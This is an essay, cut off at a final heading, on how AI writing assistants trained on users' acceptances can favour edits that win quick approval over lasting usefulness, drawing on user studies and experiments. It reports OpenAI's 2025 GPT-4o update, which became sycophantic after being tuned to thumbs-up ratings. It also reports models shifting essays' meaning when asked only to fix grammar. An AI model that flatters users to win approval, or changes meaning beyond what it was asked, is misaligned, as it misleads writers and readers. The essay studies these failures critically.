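# Short-term approval and long-term usefulness when writing assistants learn from user choices

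## Writing assistants and the choices they learn from

An AI writing assistant is software that suggests text or edits while a person writes. Most current assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. The writer decides what to do with each suggestion, and the software usually records the decision. Companies can train the next version on those records, assuming that people mostly take the suggestions they find good and leave the rest.

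That assumption is reasonable up to a point, but writers often accept a new sentence within seconds, judging it by little more than how it looks. The edit that looks best may not be the most helpful for finishing the document, for the people who read it, or for the writer's later work.

A lot of writing now passes through such tools. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, and writing is still one of its top three uses. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it.

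### Forms of assistance and the traces they leave

Grammar checkers, predictive text and chat assistants are part of everyday writing, as *Voice Under Revision* (2026) points out. They differ in what they offer and in what a company can learn from the user's reaction.

The simplest form of writing assistance is completion. The assistant guesses the next few words, and the writer either presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. The log records whether the writer accepted each suggestion, and the share accepted is the acceptance rate. Failure to accept a suggestion is weak evidence that the writer disliked it, since they may never have looked at it.

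In rewriting, the writer selects a passage and asks for a shorter or more formal version. The writer can then accept the result, reject it, undo it or pick one of several versions. Whether doing nothing counts as acceptance depends on the interface. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes systems that put the new text directly into the document and let the writer undo the change. A writer who does nothing in such a system has accepted the edit, whereas in a system with an "accept" button the same inaction rejects it.

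Drafting produces whole passages from a request or a set of notes. It mostly happens in chat, though *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) notes that many tools now add a "canvas", where the user and the assistant can both change the text beside the conversation. What the user does to a draft is informative. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat the user's own corrections as feedback that arises naturally in the course of work, whereas comparisons from hired annotators cost money. They measure the amount of correction as an edit cost: the more a user has to change, the worse the draft presumably was. (The users in their experiments were simulated, with GPT-4 doing the editing.)

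People often copy a draft into another program, and the assistant's log doesn't show what they do with it there. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) avoided this problem by saving participants' text every five seconds of activity, along with the full chat. In its first study, 100 people with access to an AI tool wrote short stories and sent the tool 357 messages in all. The research found that AI drafts were a central part of the writing process, but that writers who asked for a draft did not necessarily use it word for word, which the chat alone could not have shown.

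A comment points out a problem without changing the text. The writer may dismiss the comment or revise the passage in a way the assistant never suggested, which makes it hard to say what the writer accepted. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) covers a related case, in which an AI suggested comments on student work and teaching assistants accepted, edited or dismissed them. The teaching assistants rarely asked for a new suggestion, because the first was typically "good enough" and they preferred to make small changes by hand. A log would show this as acceptance, although the acceptance was fairly lukewarm.

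All of these acts are user choices, meaning logged acts that reveal a preference. Ratings such as a thumbs-up belong here too.

### What people do after the first answer

In a chat, the user's reaction usually comes as another message. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied these messages in about 250,000 English writing sessions from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They used GPT-4o to label each user message as a new request or one of eleven kinds of follow-up. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that the follow-up labels were right about 79% of the time for Bing Copilot and 85% for WildChat.

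Users explicitly expressed pleasure or displeasure, or sent mere courtesies, in only 1 to 5% of sessions. More commonly, at 18 to 30%, they reworded or expanded their request, asked questions about the output, asked for more of it, or told the assistant to change it.

Mysore and colleagues then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many measurements to a few patterns, to see which kinds of follow-up tend to occur together. Seven patterns explained 80 to 85% of the variation between sessions. Most of these patterns consisted of one kind of follow-up, so sessions full of questions form a separate pattern from sessions full of requests for alternatives.

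The patterns also depended on what the person was writing. People who wanted something catchy typically asked for more options. One user who sold handmade knives, for example, got an eye-catching subject line for a sales email and then asked for ten others. Nothing in the request suggests that the first subject line was bad, so a system that treated that request as a rejection would probably learn the wrong thing. People writing cover letters and similar documents often asked about professional norms and added facts that the assistant could not have known, such as their own skills and experience. When users changed the style of an email or a summary, they often did so to suit its readers, so the log records some of the thought that writers give to their readers.

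This evidence has gaps. The researchers kept only sessions in which the user wrote at least twice, so they left out people who took the first answer and people who gave up after it. They also could not ask users what they had meant. The logs date from 2023 and 2024, and people may work differently with today's much stronger models.

Even a clear follow-up message can be hard to interpret as a judgment of the assistant's response. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message may combine a correction with a separate request, and proposes separating the two before training on either. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to label exchanges good, bad, or unknown, based on whether the user's next message showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. By July 2025 it labeled more than four times as many exchanges good as bad, but these labels describe only how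 people felt one message later.

### How choices train an assistant

Preference-based training means adjusting a model so that it produces the outputs people choose over the alternatives. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions, and then:

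1. They collect comparisons. A person sees two or more responses to the same request and says which is better.
2. They fit a reward model. This is a second model, which learns from the comparisons to give any response a score, with higher scores for the sort of thing people picked.
3. They adjust the assistant. It writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

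Developers use a reward model because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a paragraph good, but most people can say which of two paragraphs they prefer. Once the model has learned from enough of these judgements, it can score far more text than people could read.

Hired annotators make many of the comparisons, but products also collect them from users by showing two answers side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Ordinary use of a writing assistant also produces comparisons. A writer who accepts an edit has in effect preferred it to the original sentence, and one who picks one of three rewrites has preferred it to the other two.

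Lambert points out that the chosen answer was better than the others on the screen, but is often not correct in any general sense. Every option may have been wrong. The reward model's score is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters.

Models can learn from users' follow-up messages as well as from comparisons. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on these messages, without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely each word of its earlier answer is. If a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely, and training discourages them. After training on 14,000 real conversations, all four models tested followed instructions slightly better on a standard test. On a creative-writing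 test, two of the four improved and the others barely changed. So what users say straight after an answer contains information about how to do better, even if nobody asked them for a rating.

User approval can also mislead a developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the new model before launch seemed to like it, but it was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days of launch.

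OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause. The company says this kind of signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### One edit at three points in time

Immediate approval means that the writer accepts an edit when the assistant offers it, prefers it to another or rates it highly. Long-term usefulness is how much the edit helps the finished document, its readers and the writer's later work, judged by the writer's own goals. A novelist who likes long sentences, for example, gains nothing from an assistant that shortens them, even if a style guide recommends short ones.

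Short-term approval and long-term usefulness often coincide. When an assistant corrects a misspelling, the writer is pleased and later readers don't encounter the error. The more interesting cases are those where the two differ, as an invented example shows.

A charity is applying for a grant to expand its reading lessons. One paragraph of the draft says that the lessons seemed to help in a pilot, though the pilot covered only two schools. The assistant offers two edits:

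- Edit A: "Our pilot showed that these lessons deliver clear gains in reading."
- Edit B: "Reading scores rose by [figure missing] in our pilot, which covered only two schools."

Edit A is smoother and more confident, but it drops the limitation. Edit B keeps the limitation and marks where a number should go. Suppose 70 of 100 writers choose A, but reviewers later give the finished proposals an average score of 5.8 out of 10 with A and 6.4 with B. These numbers are invented to illustrate a possibility and are not evidence of how often it occurs.

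When the assistant offers the edits, users choose A over B by 70 to 30. This is the judgement that gets logged, and a reward model trained on it would score A above B. The assistant would then write more sentences like A.

When the reviewers read the finished proposal, they score B 0.6 points higher. The charity wants the grant, so by its own goals B was the more useful edit. The reviewers' score is a delayed outcome, a result that someone can observe only after the choice. It might arrive months later in an email that the assistant never handles. The text may also have changed by then, if a colleague put the two schools back in or somebody looked up the missing figure. Companies can at least measure retention, which is how much of the accepted text remains at some later time, but text can remain in a document without persuading a reviewer.

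The writer's next proposal offers a last chance to judge the edit. Someone who had to hunt for the missing figure may include it without prompting next time. Or they may come to rely on the assistant to notice such gaps, and do worse without it. The example does not measure this, and real logs seldom do either. Mysore and colleagues took users' questions about professional norms as a sign that people want to learn as well as finish the document, but they could not see whether the next cover letter was any better. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which looked for signs of learning in public chat logs, leaves the question of lasting learning to experiments and to studies that follow people over time. This kind of research is harder for writing than for programming, because a programmer's errors tend to show up in the conversation, while a writer's reasons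 for choosing one sentence over another may never appear there.

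## Why writers accept edits that do not serve the document

People can prefer writing suggestions that slow them down. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, Quinn and Zhai (2016) had people copy text on a mobile keyboard that showed word suggestions always, never, or only when they were likely enough to be right. The more readily suggestions appeared, the fewer keys people pressed and the better they liked the keyboard, but the longer they took on average. Reading a suggestion and deciding what to do with it took more time than the saved keystrokes gave back.

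*Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, a 2023 analysis of 15,162 mobile users, found that slower typists used suggestions more often and lost time as a result. But speed may not have been what they wanted, since they also used suggestions for other purposes, such as correcting a word. Someone who can never remember how to spell "accommodate" may be happy to lose half a second to get it right.

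In *Learning to Suggest Phrases*, Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017) trained a system on what writers accepted, which makes it closer to today's assistants. They paid 74 people to review a well-known restaurant chain, offered them six-word phrases as they typed, and logged how many words of each phrase they took. They then used these logs to estimate how well a new model would do, so they didn't have to recruit more writers. The estimate gave more weight to acceptances of phrases that the new model was more likely than the old one to offer. On this estimate, the trained model did better than one that only predicted the next words.

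Arnold and colleagues knew that the number of accepted words was only a proxy for helpfulness. Their method couldn't distinguish phrases that people accepted for convenience from phrases that gave them a better idea. They also worried that someone who meant to write a negative review might accept a favourable phrase because it was grammatical and colourful. A system that learned from that choice would offer more praise to people with complaints.

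### How writers decide

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what writers think when an assistant suggests text. They asked 19 people to write a short statement about the effects of social media on society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested text that the researchers had deliberately slanted for or against social media. Right after each session, they replayed it to the writer, stopping at each suggestion to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 people from an earlier, similar experiment, 462 of whom had written without AI.

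The writers accepted a suggestion mainly because they agreed with it, admired the prose, found accepting it easier than composing, or treated it as a starting point they could change later.

Participants often agreed only loosely with the suggestions they accepted. One accepted sentences that "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but took several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". That is a weak reason to accept a sentence, since most sentences about social media that aren't wrong still don't belong in a particular essay.

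The logs fit this account. For each suggestion a writer saw on a topic, the finished essay contained about 4.4 more words on that topic, about two of which the writer had typed unaided. So suggestions seem to influence even the sentences people write themselves. The participants still felt in control because they could always reject or edit what they saw, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

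Some people rejected suggestions that didn't sound like them or match their experience, and one trained writer typed quickly to keep suggestions from appearing. The effects may also be weaker with ordinary assistants, which don't push one opinion and often wait for the user to ask. Nobody graded the essays, so the interviews explain why people accept text but don't show that it made the essays worse.

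### Judging one sentence at a time

A writer shown one suggested sentence tends to judge it without considering the rest of the document. Suppose an assistant offers to end a paragraph with a one-line summary. It is accurate and reads well, so the writer accepts it, and does the same for the next nineteen paragraphs. Each choice is reasonable, but together the twenty summaries make the report tedious to read.

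Writing tools encourage people to judge edits without checking them against the whole document. *TreeWriter* (2026) notes that assistants built into an editor typically handle the selected sentence or paragraph without considering the structure around it. *LogicTree* (2026) reports interviews with six academic writers, five of whom said that AI tools helped mainly by checking local wording. To see whether a change still fitted the rest of the paper, the writers had to reread large parts of it, sometimes all of it, which few people will do for every edit they accept.

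The effects of accepting small suggestions can add up. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that image captions written with predictive text were shorter than those written without it and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. Any dullness probably came from many accepted words together rather than from a single one.

Larger edits can change what a text argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares how humans and three language models revised the same essay drafts. All three models moved the essays in the same direction, far from both the original drafts and the human revisions. They altered the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. In a separate comparison, heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

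A writer can easily approve one edit that turns "will" into "may", but after ten such edits, an argument may no longer take a side. A careful writer might still have stopped some of the changes in the revision test, where models rewrote whole essays with nobody checking each change.

### Fluent prose seems correct

Readers tend to believe text that is easy to read. This used to be fairly sensible, because polished prose took education and editing, and people who had put in that work had often checked their facts as well. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that polished prose now takes almost no effort to produce, but readers still trust it. In its experiment, people could not tell fluent but false text from true text. They gave the false text an average score of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a gap that chance could easily explain.

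*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that even evaluators looking for errors in chatbot answers recognised fewer of them as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

Several writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed took the assistant's good style as a sign of knowledge. One said they "kinda started believing in it" because the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject, though the assistant had done no research. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3, so trusting them is more often justified, but their remaining mistakes are as well written as the rest of their text.

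### Accepting takes less effort than composing

Writers composing a sentence have to remember something, decide what to say about it and find the words, but to accept a suggested sentence they only have to read it and find nothing wrong. Bhat's participants acknowledged this, and one said it took more effort to come up with a sentence than to read one and "decide if I agree with it".

Saving effort does not always save time. People who wrote with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimate that the ordinary pauses of people writing without AI would account for only 72 of those seconds, so much of the rest probably went on reading suggestions. This resembles what Quinn and Zhai found on keyboards, except that here people finished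 slightly sooner.

People put in even less effort once they stop reading closely. Two participants read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing the tab key without reading to the end of the sentence. Better suggestions could make this worse. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) models how people adapt to a phone keyboard. Its simulated typists used suggestions more as accuracy rose, but they could also come to rely on them too much and fail more often. The best balance came when 60–70% of suggestions were right. That range shouldn't be applied to essays, because the simulated typists were choosing single words, but an assistant that is nearly always right gives people little reason to keep checking.

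### Text on the page becomes the default

People often keep whatever is already in place. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) summarises some of the best-known evidence, which concerns pensions. At four American companies, 25 to 43% of new employees were in the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up for it, compared with 86 to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Such a large gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in what employees wanted for their retirement.

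A suggested sentence can work the same way. One of Bhat's participants said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default," and another described leaving a suggestion in because they agreed with it. The suggestions actually disappeared unless the writer accepted them, but it didn't feel that way to the person writing. When an assistant puts its edits straight into the document, they are the default, because they stay unless the writer removes them.

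Many chat assistants list their proposed revisions and then offer to apply all of them, so accepting everything takes one click while choosing among them takes many. If this default were the only reason writers accept edits that don't serve the document, an interface that made them decide on each revision separately would fix the problem. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this change and a more demanding one.

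### Asking writers for reasons

The experiment took place in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for revising it. The researchers had designed four of the eight to be sound and four to be flawed:

- one recommended an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references;
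- one recommended a source of data that had nothing to do with the project;
- one interpreted possible results illogically;
- one recommended a structure that was wrong for a proposal, with the main hypothesis after a long background section.

In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 others also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Another 62 students first saw an option to accept all the suggestions at once.

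Requiring students to decide on each edit separately made almost no difference to how many accepted every edit. About 32% of students who could accept everything with one click did so, compared with 31% of those who had to make eight separate decisions. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted every edit, although the difference between them and those who only made separate decisions fell just short of statistical significance.

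Giving reasons had a clearer effect on which suggestions the students accepted. Students who only chose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who also explained their choices accepted 41%. Students accepted 81% of the sound suggestions without giving reasons and 86% when giving them, a difference that could be chance. Giving reasons had therefore not simply made them more suspicious of all suggestions.

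Many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were thin, such as "stronger evidence", "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Some students relied on a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always nice, without asking whether the suggested evidence was relevant or even real. Others repeated the assistant's claim that the change would improve the flow.

Even a correct rejection could rest on a poor reason. When students rejected the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Only 14 rejections mentioned that the claim might be false. A student who thinks a proposal should leave out opposing evidence will reject this false claim, but will also reject good advice to include such evidence.

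Tao and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. The extra time spent writing a reason may have helped as much as the reasoning itself. The activity was ungraded, and nobody checked whether the revised proposals were better. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than the percentages themselves.

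### Costs that come later or fall on readers

Accepting an edit gives the writer a finished sentence immediately, but any problems often appear later, and people tend to give later problems too little weight. Beshears and colleagues show how this can reverse a decision, with an example that fits reference checking quite well. Suppose the check takes 4 units of effort and saves 6 units of trouble afterwards, and the writer counts anything not immediate at half its value. The day before, the writer weighs an effort of 2 against a benefit of 3 and plans to check. When the edit is on the screen, the effort counts in full, so the writer weighs 4 against 3 and accepts the edit without checking.

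Writers could learn from such mistakes if they found out about them. Beshears and colleagues note that people learn to return videos on time by paying late fees, but are much less likely to learn what is good for them when they get little feedback. Writers often get little feedback. For example, a charity that is turned down for a grant may get a polite letter that doesn't mention the sentence that put the reviewers off.

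Some of the harm from a bad edit falls on readers, who puzzle over a vague paragraph or believe a wrong figure when the writer isn't there to see it. They may also form a mistaken idea of the writer, which is the subject of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Experiments that compare writers' approval with readers' reactions can show how often writers approve edits that cause these problems.

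### The case for trusting choices

Writers' choices still have some value as evidence. Even without giving reasons, the students accepted more of the sound suggestions than of the flawed ones. Writers also know what they mean to say and how they want to sound, which no outside judge knows.

Asking people what they want may be a poor substitute for watching what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. After 15 comparisons each, 750 in all, the participants ranked the four factors by importance.

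On average, the participants put urgency first, but it had almost no relation to what they had chosen. Effort mattered most. They also mentioned urgency more over time, in 20% of the reasons they gave when choosing and 66% of their answers to the final survey. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking.

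The researchers then wrote simple rules for predicting the choices. A rule that weighted the factors as people had ranked them was right 57.7% of the time, slightly worse than one that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule based on people's behaviour was right 61.3% of the time. Its advantage over self-reports is real but small, and the behavioural weights came from the same set of comparisons, which favoured that rule. The participants were also choosing which emails to hand over in invented situations, not whether to accept an edit.

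The 61.3% measures how well the rule predicts what people pick. Nobody drafted the emails or checked whether AI help improved them, so even a rule that predicted every choice correctly could not have shown that the choices were good.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks itself by observing what its owner eats. The owner likes crisps but buys only small bags, to avoid eating too many. The pantry orders larger bags, the owner finishes them, and the pantry's predictions come true. It has learned what the owner will eat, not what the owner wants to eat, and more data of the same kind would only improve the predictions. A writing assistant could likewise learn to predict very accurately which edits a tired writer accepts without learning which edits serve the document.

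Kleinberg and colleagues also give an example in which self-reports may be the better guide. An audit of Facebook found that its feed, which ranks posts by how likely users are to engage with them, placed posts from friends of another race lower. Users told the researchers that they valued both groups' posts equally, though people may not admit to such a bias. The bias did not appear in Facebook's friend recommendations, where users choose more deliberately.

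Kleinberg and colleagues point out that automatic responses sometimes work better than careful thought, especially when situations recur and people have had the chance to learn from them. A person who answers thirty similar emails a day can probably tell at a glance whether a suggested reply will do, but may be a poor judge of a grant proposal, which they write once a year.

How much can be learned from an acceptance also depends on the share of suggested edits that are sound. In the student experiment, half were. At the acceptance rates of students who gave no reasons, about 55% of accepted suggestions would be sound, only slightly more than the share offered. At the rates of students who gave reasons, about 68% would be. If 90% of an assistant's suggestions were sound and writers accepted them at the rates of students who gave no reasons, about 92% of accepted suggestions would be sound,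 mostly because the assistant was already good and only a little because of the writers' judgement.

### Mistakes and trade-offs

A writer may have good reason to accept an edit that makes a document worse. A manager with an hour before her train may accept a bland but adequate meeting summary, knowing she could write a better one, because the hour is worth more to her than the improvement. By her own goals, the edit was useful. A colleague who accepts the same summary because he thinks it records every decision, when it omits one, has made a mistake, but his acceptance looks the same as hers in the log.

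The economists Beshears and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the preferences that a person's choices reveal and the person's actual interests. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla likes chocolate, but an employee who puts all his retirement savings into his employer's shares may only be misunderstanding the risk. For writing, a reasonable test is whether the writer would make the same choice again after seeing the result.

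Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which people's choices are less likely to match their interests: the person accepted a default, the decision was complex, the person had little experience of the results, somebody was marketing one of the options, or the consequences came later. Accepting an AI edit can involve all five. An assistant's claim that its edit improved the flow, for example, was in a sense marketing, and the students who repeated the claim had believed it. Accepting a spelling correction involves hardly any of the five, so that choice is probably a good guide to what the writer wanted.

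The student experiment offers another way to tell considered trade-offs from mistakes. If people stop accepting an edit once they have to explain why they want it, they probably weren't making a considered trade-off. By that measure, when students accepted flawed suggestions without giving reasons, a fair share of those choices were mistakes of inattention. But giving a reason for an edit doesn't show that the choice was a considered trade-off, because people also stand by a choice when they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. A student who took the extra time to write a reason for citing a made-up theory still did not know that the theory was made up.

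## Experiments that compare writers' approval with the results

An assistant can help people write a better document and still seem less helpful to them. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) found this in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, a study of 297 people who wrote 594 short policy and business papers.

### An assistant that asks before it drafts

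Everyone wrote with GPT-5.3, in a chat window beside an editable page. For 144 people, the assistant simply did what they asked. For the other 153, the first request opened a panel with fields for what the paper should say, who would read it, how it should affect that reader and how detailed it should be. After the writer filled these in, a second panel broke the task into parts, with options for the analysis, the structure and the issues to consider. The assistant wrote a draft only after this second step.

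Each person wrote two papers, one about a four-day week for a city's employees and one about hybrid work at a large company. The panels appeared only for the first paper. Everyone used the ordinary assistant for the second, so any remaining difference would suggest that people had learned something from the panels.

Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the papers from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as argument and evidence. First papers written with the panels scored 0.089 points higher on average. The standardised difference (Hedges' g, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) was 0.29. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random paper from the panel group would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For second papers, g was 0.21, which corresponds to about 56%. People who had used the panels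 also wrote clearer requests to the assistant the second time, though 40% of all participants just pasted in the task text.

The panel group nevertheless rated the assistant 0.342 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They felt less in control and reported a higher mental load (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0). They had also spent longer on the first paper (27.8 minutes, compared with 16.4).

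Those ratings may have been reasonable. Eleven extra minutes is a long time to spend on a small improvement, and some writers would be right to refuse. But people gave the ratings right after the first paper, before they could benefit on the second. Both groups took just under 11 minutes on that second paper. The raters also hadn't seen the paper they would have written without the panels.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra time alone. Adjusting for time left the result unchanged, but people had chosen how long to spend, so the adjustment can't show what the ordinary group would have done with another eleven minutes.

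The scores also depend on an AI judge. Two people rated each of 107 papers, and their agreement with the judge was moderate, at 0.456 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the first papers in this sample, the human raters saw a larger advantage for the panels than the judge did, 0.44 points against 0.07. This is somewhat reassuring, but layout may have influenced the human ratings. The AI's first scores were sensitive to layout, and papers from the panel group had more headings, so the researchers removed the formatting and had the AI score the papers again. The human raters saw the papers with their original formatting, which may have raised their ratings of the panel group's papers.

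Three days later, the researchers asked participants what they had written about. Among those who replied, 65% of the panel group and 46% of the ordinary group could name the topic of the first paper, and 54% and 38% could name the topic of the second. The test was easy, since an answer counted even if the person mixed up the order of the papers. Only 159 people replied, about half of those invited. The two groups dropped out at nearly the same rate, which makes a serious bias less likely, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be small or very large.

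The researchers did not preregister the study (publish their planned analysis before collecting the data). This matters most for the weaker results, such as the advantage on the second paper, which was barely statistically significant. But the main result fits earlier research, cited by Kewenig and colleagues, in which students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less.

### What readers conclude about the writer

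For a political opinion, a good outcome might be that readers understand what the writer thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* tested this with 1,501 British adults. For each of three political proposals, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The writers edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use their own paragraph or the AI's to explain their view to someone.

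Writers chose the AI's paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, with no preference in the rest. Convenience can't explain much of this preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better than they had. They edited it in only 23% of cases.

A separate group of 10,017 people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, and rated both the text and its writer on 29 qualities. The main analysis left out cases where the writer had preferred their own version, so it covers only AI text that a writer would plausibly have used. The AI changed the ratings on all 29 qualities. On 100-point scales, readers rated its paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. They also took the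 writers to be richer and better educated.

When asked whether they were happy for AI to make their writing clearer, the writers gave an average answer of 81 out of 100, so in this respect their preference for the AI's paragraphs matched what they wanted. The average was only 35 when they were asked about AI making their politics seem more extreme. The researchers also compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves. On average, the impressions were less accurate when AI had helped, even though many writers had picked the AI's version as a better expression of their opinion.

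AI assistance served writers better when their main goal was to persuade people. In a later experiment with 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones. In another experiment, readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and they gave AI-assisted writers 1.6 pence more. The advantage was largest where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and the AI paragraphs were no more persuasive than the writers' own where it had changed those impressions little. This may be a success by the writer's goals, even if readers' trust rests on a partly false impression of the writer.

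To test whether the writers had simply not realised what the AI was doing, the researchers recruited 669 more and warned some of them, before they edited and again before they chose, that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme. The warnings had no detectable effect on either decision. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but writers who know about this tendency may still not notice it in the paragraph on the screen.

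The researchers then tried to reduce the exaggeration in the text itself, with another 769 writers. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position had little effect. It worked better to have the assistant produce several versions and select one using two trained models. One model predicted how extreme each version would seem to readers, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system picked the version for which the two predictions were closest, which reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

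Writers preferred the more faithful AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that kept whichever version its users preferred would therefore have rejected the more faithful one. But the more faithful version also lost about a quarter of the clarity and confidence that AI usually added, both of which writers had said they wanted. Readers seem to form impressions of clarity, confidence and extremity together, so it is hard to make a writer sound less extreme without also making them sound less sure.

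The researchers preregistered all of these experiments and used large samples. But the writers had little at stake because they were giving political opinions to strangers. Someone writing to an employer or a relative would probably edit more than 23% of the time.

### Corrections that change the meaning

The trial of 100 people in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also compared approval with the finished text. Participants wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 had it write a large part of the essay. These heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

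These participants had noticed what they had lost but were still content, which is reasonable for a paid online task. The researchers assigned access to the AI at random, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more likely to leave the writing to the AI, which could explain some of the increase in neutral essays among heavy users.

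The comparison of human and AI revisions in the same work avoids this problem. It uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. An expert commented on each draft and the student revised it before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers could see how the students revised without AI. They gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to fixing only its grammar.

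The researchers compared meanings using software that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They found that the models shifted the essays' numbers in a common direction, even when fixing only the grammar. The students' own revisions changed the numbers less, and in different ways from one essay to the next.

A writer could easily miss such a change. For example, one student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. The new sentence is grammatical and sounds much like the old one, but its reason now contradicts its conclusion.

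Other, less dramatic changes were more common. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. Essays that had argued from personal experience became more impersonal.

New wording can produce a large change in the numbers without altering any claim, so a large change isn't necessarily bad. Some of the experts' comments also asked for changes of substance, which may have conflicted with the instruction to fix only grammar. The three models were smaller, cheaper ones, and stronger models may follow such instructions better. No writer checked the revisions, so we don't know how many of these changes people would have accepted.

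The same research looked at reviews of papers submitted to a large AI conference. Reviewers there are not supposed to use AI, and senior colleagues can see their names, so they have good reason to be careful. The researchers took 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper for being unclear, while the AI reviews gave slightly higher scores. Different people submitted the two reviews, so we can't tell what the AI users would have written themselves. But they submitted these reviews under their own names, which suggests that professional pride doesn't always lead to thorough checking.

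### Sounding like yourself

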